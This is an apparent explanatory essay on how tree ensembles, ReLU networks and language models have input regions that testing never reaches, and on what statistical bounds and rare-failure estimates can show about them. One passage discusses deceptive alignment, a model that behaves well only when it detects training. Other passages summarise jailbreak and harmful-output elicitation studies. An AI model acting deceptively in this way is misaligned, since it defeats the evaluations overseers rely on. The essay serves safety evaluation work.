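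Real ensembles are often this accurate. Devos and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble of 50 trees that told handwritten 2s from 4s with 99% accuracy on test images. They did not measure its missing mass, but if half of new images fell in unseen configurations, accuracy on that half would have to be at least 98%. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that forests of ordinary trees may need hundreds or thousands of trees to be accurate. A forest of that size usually has far more configurations than any dataset could include, so accurate forests often have very low coverage by count.

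One reason is that training assigns a value to each leaf, not to each configuration. The 8-tree housing ensemble has at most 8 × 32 = 256 leaves, and each contains training examples. Each tree divides all 20,600 examples among at most 32 leaves, an average of at least about 644 per leaf. The unobserved configurations, at least 94.7% of the total, are new combinations of leaves that the data did reach.

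A new combination of leaves usually differs only slightly from one that occurs in the training data. When an input crosses a threshold, its leaf can change only in trees that use that threshold. If no two trees share a threshold, each crossing changes at most one leaf. A new input close to a training example may therefore have a configuration that no example has had, but share most of its leaves with that example.

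Because the output is a sum of leaf values, changing a few leaves has a limited effect on it. Suppose a forest of 100 trees averages leaf values between 0 and 1 and predicts "yes" above 0.5. A training example scores 0.85, and a new input reaches a different leaf in 12 of the trees. Even if the value drops from 1 to 0 in all 12, the score falls by only 12/100, to 0.73, and the prediction is still "yes". In general, if the leaves differ in d of such a forest's M trees, the score can change by at most d/M. The change is usually much smaller, because neighbouring leaves often hold similar values and some of the differences cancel out.

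An experiment by Devos and colleagues supports this account, at least for small random changes. They altered test examples with changes chosen to flip the predicted label and, separately, with random changes of the same size to the same number of features. Overall, the random changes affected far fewer leaves. The difference was smaller on datasets with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees test. The chosen changes show that an input can be close to a test example and still reach many different leaves.

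The argument is also weaker for inputs that are far from every training example. The leaves they reach may never have occurred together in a similar combination, and in a boosted ensemble the leaf values depend on each other. A leaf in a later tree may hold −3 because an earlier leaf was 3 too high for the training examples that reached both. An input that reaches the later leaf without the earlier one has 3 subtracted from its score, although it didn't have that error.

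## Do neural networks and language models have the same gap?

Some neural networks also divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and data can miss most of them. The gap is wider than in a tree ensemble, because the network can give many different outputs within each region. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which makes almost any output possible in principle, so we have to ask how probable an output is.

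### On-off patterns in a ReLU network

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is on and passes the total to the next layer. Otherwise it is off and passes on 0. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and off.

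We can build a small network that resembles the earlier two-tree example. It has one input, x, and two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 5). The network outputs the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

| Unit 1, unit 2 | Inputs that fit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on, off | 0 < x ≤ 5 | x |
| on, on | x > 5 | 10 − x |
| off, on | none | never produced |

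The regions are the same as for the two trees, and again one of the four combinations is impossible. But the output now varies within a region. In the tree ensemble, a single example at x = 6 shows the output for every input above 5. In the network, the output is 4 at x = 6 but −990 at x = 1,000, even though both inputs have the same activation pattern, and it keeps falling as x rises.

Larger networks work the same way. Once we know the activation pattern, we can delete the units that are off and let the others pass on their totals unchanged. Only weighted sums remain, and they combine into a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore has one linear formula for each activation pattern.

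With d inputs, the formula has d + 1 unknown numbers. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs needs at least d + 1 examples from the same region to find them, but someone who also has the network's weights needs only one, because that example's pattern determines the whole formula.

Different activation patterns can also share a formula. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x and y, and six units. Inputs can produce only seven of the 2⁶ = 64 on-off combinations, and these seven use three formulas: 0, −x and −y. The number of activation patterns can therefore differ from the number of linear regions, which are the parts of the input space where the network follows one formula. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. The counts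 below are for activation patterns unless stated otherwise.

### Counting the patterns of one layer

In a network with one layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat cut through the input space. With one input the cut is a point, with two it is a line, and with three it is a plane. If there are n units and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

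Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Adding one cut at a time shows where the formula comes from. Two crossing lines divide a flat surface into four regions. A third line crosses the other two at two points, which divide it into three segments. Each segment splits one region in two, so the total rises to 4 + 3 = 7. The formula also gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. A network reaches this maximum if its cuts have no special alignment, such as two parallel lines or three lines through one point.

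For 100 units and 10 inputs, the sum is about 1.9 × 10¹³. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, on-off lists, so inputs can produce at most about one in every 6.5 × 10¹⁶ of them. But if there are at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives 2ⁿ, and every list can be reachable.

A hundred one-test trees spread evenly over 10 features have at most 11¹⁰ configurations, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰. The layer of 100 units can have about 750 times as many regions, because its cuts can be at any angle to the feature axes.

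### How depth raises the maximum

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that networks with many layers can have far more linear regions than one-layer networks with the same number of units. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) strengthened the result and explained it as a kind of folding.

Two units can fold a line in half. The sum of max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is the distance of x from 0, so 3 and −3 give the same value. If a unit in the next layer switches on when this sum exceeds 1, it switches at both x = 1 and x = −1, making two cuts instead of one. With more units, a layer can fold the line more times, and the next layer repeats each of its cuts in every fold.

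If each layer has n units, and n is a multiple of the number of inputs d, a layer can fold every input n/d times. This makes (n/d)^d copies of whatever the later layers do. For L layers, Montúfar and colleagues show that the maximum number of linear regions is at least:

(n/d)^(d(L − 1)) × ( C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) )

The maximum can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. It cannot exceed 2 to the power of the total number of units, because each region has a different on-off list.

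### Why typical networks have fewer regions

A network needs carefully chosen weights to fold its inputs so neatly. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied how many regions a network has with random starting weights, and how training changes that number. They proved an upper limit on the average number of regions per unit of volume before training. The limit depends on the total number of units, N, but not on the number of layers. A less formal argument suggests that the whole input space has about N^d/d! regions when N is much larger than d.

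The table compares this estimate with the two formulas for the maximum, using 100 units each time.

| Inputs | Maximum, one layer of 100 | Maximum, five layers of 20 | Typical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | at least 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | about 5,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | at least 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | about 2.8 × 10¹³ |

Depth usually adds little to the number of regions. As we move along a straight line through the input space, we enter a new region whenever a unit switches on or off. A deep network can have exponentially more regions only if its units switch many times along the line. A unit's total input must then repeatedly rise and fall across its switching threshold. This requires either very large swings or weights that place many small swings exactly at the threshold. Random weights are unlikely to produce either, and both seem difficult to learn through training.

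Hanin and Rolnick tested this on networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. They counted the regions on flat slices through the input space and found about N²/2, with little change over 20 rounds of training. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points on a plane. For its 96 units, the estimate is 96²/2, or 4,608 regions. The number of regions rose only by a small factor as the network memorised more points.

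These results are good evidence that training doesn't bring networks close to the theoretical maximum. The total could still be large, because the slices had only one or two dimensions and the digit images have 784. When there are more inputs than units, Hanin and Rolnick's proven limit becomes 2^N. For 96 units that is about 8 × 10²⁸, which is the number of possible on-off lists, so the limit doesn't rule any out.

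### Listing the regions

Hanin and Rolnick listed the regions on a slice much as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada did for trees, but added one unit at a time instead of one tree. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) lists and plots all the linear regions of some small trained networks.

Counting linear regions soon becomes impractical for larger networks. Stargalla and colleagues proved that even with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), no method can count the regions of every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is already hard to decide whether a network has more than one region. Under similar assumptions, no efficient method can give even a very rough estimate of the number for all networks. These results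 concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse.

The way the regions fit together is easier to describe. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. With 10 inputs, the average is at most 20, even if there are trillions of regions. In the paper's experiments, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

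### How many regions the data occupies

As with trees, we can find the patterns that a dataset produces by running each example through the model. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports counts of these patterns in networks with three hidden layers, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits that were not in the training data. A standard compression method first reduced each image to 10 numbers, which kept about half of the variation between images.

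The last column of the table applies Good's formula to these counts. The formula uses the number of patterns that occur exactly once, which we can narrow down from the total number of patterns. If 10,000 images produce 9,540 patterns, at least 9,080 must occur only once, because each of the others takes up at least two images.

| Units per layer | Patterns from 10,000 images | Estimated chance that the next image has a new pattern |
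|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 40 | at most 0.4% |
| 7 | 1,220 | at most 12% |
| 15 | 7,430 | 49% to 74% |
| 25 | 9,540 | 91% to 95% |

Only small networks can avoid the gap, and they may be less accurate. The network with 3 units per layer got only about 60% of the test images right. Even the largest network in the table, which has 75 units, has a different pattern for nearly every image. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, a network of that size has around a trillion regions, and the images occupy about one in a hundred million of them.

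A wider network comes even closer to one pattern per example. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), 2,000 held-out points produced an average of 1,988 patterns in networks with 1,024 hidden units. At least 1,976 of these must have occurred only once, so the estimated chance that another point would produce a new pattern is about 99%.

The data also reveal little about the regions they do occupy. With 10 inputs, an observer who can't see the weights needs at least 11 examples from a region to find its formula. The 25-unit networks averaged about 1.05 images per region.

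Knowing the formula of one region may still help with another if their formulas are nearly the same. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tests this by merging regions whose formulas have similar weights. Some regions merged in networks with 15 units per layer, but almost none did in networks with 50 units per layer when the images were reduced to 10 or more numbers.

As with trees, a new pattern rarely means an unrelated output. Moving to a neighbouring region switches one unit, and the output doesn't jump at the boundary. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves that switching one unit makes only a limited (rank-one) change to the region's formula. An input close to a familiar example therefore often gets a similar output. Further away, many units may have switched, and even a small difference between two formulas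 can produce a large difference in output.

### Language models and the number of prompts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, called the prompt, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose the next token and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation with the longer text until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

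We can't describe most language models with a list of linear regions. They multiply some of their internal values together, so fixing which units are on does not leave a linear formula. We can instead count their possible prompts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L prompts of length L, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of 10 tokens. A training text of 20 trillion tokens contains fewer than 20 trillion passages of that length, so it includes at most about two in every 10³⁴ possible prompts.

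Most of the missing prompts are nonsense that nobody would type, so this share, like the share of tree configurations, is a poor guide to how often the model will receive new input.

### Why reachability must become probability

Whether an output is reachable depends on the decoding procedure. The simplest random decoding draws each token according to the model's probabilities. The probability of a whole output is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. If every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million.

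The last step of the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so the product of these probabilities is also above zero for every sequence within the length limit. (On a real computer, the smallest probabilities may round to zero.) Every output is therefore reachable from every prompt, even in an untrained model. A model that gives dangerous instructions in half of its answers has the same reachable outputs as one that gives them with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

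One solution is to set a minimum probability. *BOReFT* (2026), which steers a language model with a short list of adjustable numbers, counts an output as reachable only if some setting of those numbers produces it with at least a chosen probability, θ, in a single attempt. The same definition works for prompts. The probabilities of all complete outputs add up to at most 1, so a single prompt can have at most 1/θ reachable outputs, or 100 if θ is 1%. The choice of θ depends on how much harm the output could do and how often people will use the model, because an output with a probability of one in a million is likely to appear in ten million answers.

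We also have to say which prompts we mean. Suppose output A has a probability of one in a million on every prompt. Output B has a probability of 50% on one strange prompt, which makes up one in a billion prompts in ordinary use, and almost zero on all others. A then appears about 2,000 times as often as B, but someone who knows the strange prompt can get B in about two attempts. An average over ordinary prompts would make B look like the smaller problem, which is misleading if anyone is searching for such prompts. Either probability is also hard to estimate from a limited number of tests.

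### Greedy and truncated decoding

Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always choosing the most probable token. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the same prompt then always gives the same output if the weights, settings and numerical environment stay the same. The numerical environment matters because different hardware may round numbers differently. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may change too.

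With greedy decoding, reachability is a useful idea again, because an output is reachable only if some prompt produces it. Most long outputs are not reachable from short prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many 11-token sequences as 10-token prompts. Each prompt produces only one output, so at most one in 50,000 of those sequences is reachable from a 10-token prompt.

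*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to prompts made of arbitrary numbers instead of real tokens. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) A model with limited numerical precision can't distinguish prompts that are too similar, so it can respond in only a finite number of ways to prompts of a given length. They conclude that the length of output a model can reliably reach grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. With a stronger assumption about precision, the total number of reachable outputs is finite even if the prompt can be any length.

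To test the first conclusion, they searched for prompts that would make models from four families (Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma) produce given texts. The search nearly always succeeded up to a certain text length, then failed abruptly. In the Qwen model they describe in most detail, this length rose almost exactly in proportion to prompt length. The most refined form of the theoretical limit was about 5 to 11 times too high, so it only roughly indicates where the failures begin. A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

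The results for greedy decoding also limit what random decoding can do. If an output has a probability above 50%, so does each of its tokens, because the output's probability is the product of theirs. Each token is then the most probable one at its step, so greedy decoding would produce the same output. An output that no prompt can produce greedily therefore never has a probability above 50%, as Meyer and colleagues point out, though it may still have a probability of 40%.

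The greedy output can be improbable under random decoding. If it has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, random decoding produces the whole text about once in 38,000 attempts. Testing only with greedy decoding may therefore reveal little about how a product that uses random decoding behaves.

Truncated sampling is a compromise between the two. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and draws one of them at random. All other tokens have a probability of exactly zero, so some outputs are unreachable from a given prompt. With k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,000, only one in 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 tokens is reachable, but that still leaves about 10³⁴, far too many to check. A slightly different prompt may also move a token from 51st place to 50th and so make it reachable. Even with truncation, we need to know how probable an output is and which prompts make it more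 probable.

### The three kinds of model compared

| Model | Unit counted | What is constant within it | Can we list them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Output configuration | The output | Often for small ensembles, but the number can grow very quickly with more trees and features |
| ReLU network | Activation pattern | The linear formula, but not the output | Only for small networks or low-dimensional slices |
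| Language model | Prompt | The probability of each output under fixed decoding settings, or the output itself under greedy decoding | Only for extremely short prompts |

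## What can a clean test result rule out?

A test result is clean if it contains no failures, which are outputs the tester considers unacceptable, such as a wrong label or a harmful answer. A clean result on random inputs can rule out a high failure rate, but we also need to know something about the model to rule out every failure outside the test set.

### Two models that pass the same tests

If a finite test set leaves out part of the input domain, two models can agree on every test input and differ elsewhere. We can build such a pair from any tree ensemble that adds up its leaf values:

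1. Start with an ensemble that has passed all the tests.
2. Choose a box in the input space that contains no test input.
3. Add a tree with one leaf that covers exactly this box. Give that leaf the value 1,000 and all the tree's other leaves the value 0.

The new ensemble's output is 1,000 higher inside the box and unchanged everywhere else. The extra tree needs at most two thresholds per feature, one for each side of the box.

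In the two-tree example, the inputs −3, −1 and 2 give outputs of 5, 5 and 6. An extra tree that adds 1,000 whenever x is above 5 changes none of these, but it raises the output at x = 6 from 5 to 1,005. A test at x = 6 would reveal this tree, but not one that adds 1,000 only between 7 and 8. Even a test in every output configuration wouldn't be enough, because the affected range can be smaller than a configuration's region. Tests can rule out every such tree only if they include every possible input. Testing every input is practical for ten yes-or-no features, which have 1,024 combinations, but not for most real domains.

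### What would exclude the second model

A tester who knows the structure of the trees can rule out the altered ensemble. Suppose the tester knows every threshold and only the leaf values are unknown, so nobody can have added a tree. Let one tree have leaves A and B on one feature, and another have leaves C and D on a second feature. The output for (B, D) must equal the output for (B, C) plus the output for (A, D) minus the output for (A, C), so three tests determine all four outputs. In general, M trees with L leaves each need at most M(L − 1) + 1 well-chosen tests. For the 8-tree housing ensemble, 249 well-chosen inputs would determine the outputs of all 385,214 configurations. However, a tester who knows the thresholds usually knows the leaf values too and can analyse the model directly.

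Another possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. If that amount is 2 and the output at x = 2 is 6, the output at x = 3 must be between 4 and 8. Tree ensembles don't satisfy this assumption, because their outputs jump at thresholds. Even for smooth models, the tests have to be close together. Covering every combination of 10 values for each of 8 features takes 100 million tests.

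A limit on a model's complexity can also let test results rule out behaviour at untested inputs. Suppose a model with one feature has constant output except for at most two jumps, and tests at −1, 2 and 6 give 5, 6 and 5. Both jumps must lie between these inputs, so the output is 5 for every x above 6. If the model could have four jumps, the two extra ones could enclose an interval with a different output almost anywhere. The limit therefore has to be tight, and the test results alone can't establish it.

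### The 3/n rule

Random testing supports a weaker conclusion without any of these assumptions. Suppose each test input is an independent draw from the deployment distribution, meaning the mix of inputs that the model will receive in use. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that one such input causes a failure. The chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%, we solve:

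(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular model is below the limit, which would also depend on what we knew before testing.

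After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which would produce 3,000 failures over ten million uses. The model may never fail, but the tests can't distinguish that from a failure rate of 0.03%. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in ten million uses, we would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses. Raising the confidence to 99% requires far fewer extra tests, since it only changes the limit from 3/n to 4.6/n, where n is the number of tests. If the tests contain one failure, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

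The rule applies to any model, however many features or configurations it has. It doesn't rule out the altered ensemble, but it puts a likely upper limit on how often inputs land in the bad box. Unlike the missing mass, the failure rate counts only inputs with bad outputs.

### Average error and the worst case

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits a trained model's average error on new inputs, based on its error on the training data. The simplest version extends the 3/n rule. Suppose a learning algorithm chooses from H possible models and finds one with no errors on n training examples. A model with an error rate of p gets through all n examples with probability at most e^(−pn). With H models to choose from, the chance that any model with an error rate above p gets through is at most H × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives a limit of:

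(ln H + 3) / n

If H is 1, this is the 3/n rule. If H is a million and n is 10,000, the limit is about 0.17%. Tree ensembles have far more possibilities. With 20,600 examples and 8 features, each test in a tree has up to about 165,000 possible splits. For an ensemble of 100 trees with 31 tests each, ln H is then about 37,000 and the limit is about 1.8, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. More refined bounds can be tighter, but they still concern average error.

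An average error rate weights each input by its probability. If the altered ensemble's bad box has a probability of one in a billion, its error rate differs from the original's by at most one in a billion. No test on a realistic dataset could detect such a difference, even though only one of the models can produce the bad output. Even an average error of exactly 0 wouldn't exclude failures on inputs with zero probability, such as a single value of a continuous feature. To show that no input in a domain causes a failure, we need to test every input or prove the claim for all of them.

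Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to care about failures too rare to appear in training. A system may process many more inputs in deployment than in training, and a change in the mix of inputs can make a rare failure common.

### When the assumptions fail

As with the missing mass, training examples can't replace fresh draws. Suppose we label 10,000 examples by tossing a coin and grow a tree until each example has its own leaf. The tree makes no errors on these examples, so the 3/n rule would put its error rate below 0.03%, but it would be wrong half the time on new examples labelled the same way.

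Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. If developers fix the failures it reveals and run it again, they have fitted the model to the test. Choosing among many versions can also mislead them. A version with a failure rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance of passing all n test cases. If 14 such versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes them all is about 51%.

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

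If the mix of inputs changes after testing, the limit has to rise. If no input becomes more than k times as probable as before, the new limit is 3k/n, which is 3% for 10,000 clean tests and a k of 100. No such limit exists if the new mix includes inputs that could never have appeared in the tests.

An adversary can create the largest change by sending only inputs that cause failures. For language models, these include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safety training. The risk then depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

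A model might also look for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behave well only in training, a possibility Wu and Hilton discuss under the name deceptive alignment. They suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every input that could occur in deployment at least a tiny probability. The probability of a dangerous input might then be far too small to measure by ordinary sampling, so this idea requires better ways to estimate small probabilities.

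### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues use this information to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly decoded answer shows a particular behaviour. They study how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries.

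Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 2/3, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000, and about 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample.

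They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate without sampling any answers.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute difference between forecast and result was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are the more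 dangerous kind of error, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Larger samples reduced the average error for the highest value among 10,000 queries, from 2.15 powers of ten with 100 queries to 1.29 with 1,000. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the dangerous instructions. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The highest probabilities were much larger in this experiment, which left less room for error on this scale.

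The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, whereas deployed models can receive billions of queries a day. They also assumed that future queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The worst queries may not follow the trend, either. For example, if a dangerous prompt makes up one in a billion queries, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no sign of it, so the forecast would miss it.

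### Measuring the risk of a single query

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, which can take a lot of computation to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and used an automated judge to identify harmful answers. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

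To avoid sampling so many answers, they used importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. They altered the model by adding a vector to its internal values to make harmful answers more likely. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in the original model and 10⁻² in the altered one. We expect it about 10 times in 1,000 answers from the altered model. Each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or 1/10,000 of a failure, so the total is about 1/1,000 of a failure. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives an estimated rate of about one in a million, which matches the answer's probability in the original model.

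Sampling from an altered model usually matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful answers would only show that the rate is below 0.6%. The estimates can still be too low if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's harmful answers. They also depend on the judge, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

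Even an accurate estimate for one request may not apply to a different wording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in ten million, but it rose to 28% for the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but a difference this large is unlikely to be only estimation error.

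A random 30% of the reworded requests also predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well. This was easier than forecasting for a real deployment because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and different versions of the same request could appear in both.

Other papers address the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explores complete answers with a random walk that favours the rare behaviour, instead of an altered model. Three more papers appeared in September and October: *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

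### Estimating the probability of a rare input

Wu and Hilton studied a different source of rare failures. They estimated how often a random input would make a small transformer choose a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and used greedy decoding, so only the input was random. There were eight kinds of input, such as strings of English words or Python code. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and found tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

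Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the chosen token in that many runs. A clean result would put an upper limit of about 4.6 in 100,000 on the token's probability, which is above the true probability of every token in the experiment.

Two of the methods used importance sampling with inputs chosen to make the token more likely. One adjusted each position separately, while the other changed one token at a time and took account of the whole input. A third method recorded the model's final internal values for many inputs, without searching for inputs that produce the token. It split each set of values into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

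The table converts their average squared errors into typical error factors. A value of 5 means estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about 5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombining internal values | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Adjusting positions separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Using the whole input | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

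These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would normally be unknown. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

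Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the token, then makes slightly changed copies of them and repeats the selection. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each step, so eight steps that each keep one in ten give one in a hundred million. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised, and recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates.

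The true values are also uncertain at this scale. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so chance can easily change its measured frequency by half. Both studies used only small models, single-token outputs and inputs made of independently chosen tokens, so their error rates may not apply to long answers from large models.

A search for inputs can miss a reachable output completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which is designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input for a chosen output. Every search would fail, but we could still estimate the probability of an output by treating the hash as random. Methods that work with internal values can give a positive estimate for an unreachable output because, as Parulekar and Liu point out, the values they generate may not correspond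 to any real input.

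## Do coverage criteria show that a model has been tested enough?

The limits we get from random testing depend only on the number of tests and failures, not on how much of the model the tests used. A coverage criterion measures this as the share of listed parts of a program or model that a test set has exercised. Programmers use such criteria to find code that no test has run, and researchers have adapted them for learned models.

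### Coverage in ordinary software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Decision coverage, often called branch coverage, also requires every decision, such as an if-statement's test, to be true at least once and false at least once. A decision may combine several conditions, and condition coverage requires the same of each condition. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) formally defines decision and condition coverage as additions to full statement coverage, but calls condition coverage "branch coverage".

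Suppose a program should open a valve if (A or B) and C are true. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, give full decision and condition coverage. But if the programmer wrote "A and B and C" by mistake, the program would pass both tests.

A stricter criterion is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough here:

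| A | B | C | Valve should open |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | yes |
| false | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |

The first two tests differ only in A, the second and third only in B, and the first and fourth only in C. The faulty program fails the first test. With n conditions, MC/DC needs tests for at least n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. According to *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), engineers use MC/DC to measure how adequately they have tested safety-critical software.

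Even full MC/DC doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that only calculates 100/(x − 7) has no decisions, so a single test at x = 1 gives full coverage by all of these criteria, but the program still fails at x = 7. Coverage also can't reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. If the valve must stay shut at high pressure but the program never checks the pressure, the tests can cover every line without exposing the problem.

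Other criteria require the tests to cover sequences or combinations. *Prioritized Process Test* (2019) describes a process as a graph of steps joined by links. Covering every link is a stronger requirement than covering every step, and testers can go further by covering every pair of consecutive links. The tests soon become too extensive, so testers have to settle for a practical level of coverage. Combinations can be even more numerous. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022) gives the example of a simple hardware design with 6.87 × 10¹⁰ combinations of settings. Simulating them all at a thousand per second would take more than two years.

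### Leaves, pairs of leaves and configurations

We can write a decision tree as a program of nested if-statements, with one return statement for each leaf. A test set that reaches every leaf then covers every statement and every branch. For an ensemble, we can count the leaves, the pairs of leaves from different trees, or the complete output configurations. The table gives these counts for the 8-tree California housing ensemble, whose trees have at most 32 leaves each.

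| Parts counted | Number in the ensemble | Number one input covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | at most 256 | 8 |
| Pairs of leaves | at most 28,672 | 28 |
| Output configurations | 385,214 | 1 |

The eight trees form 28 pairs, and each pair of trees has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of leaves, for a total of 28,672 leaf pairs.

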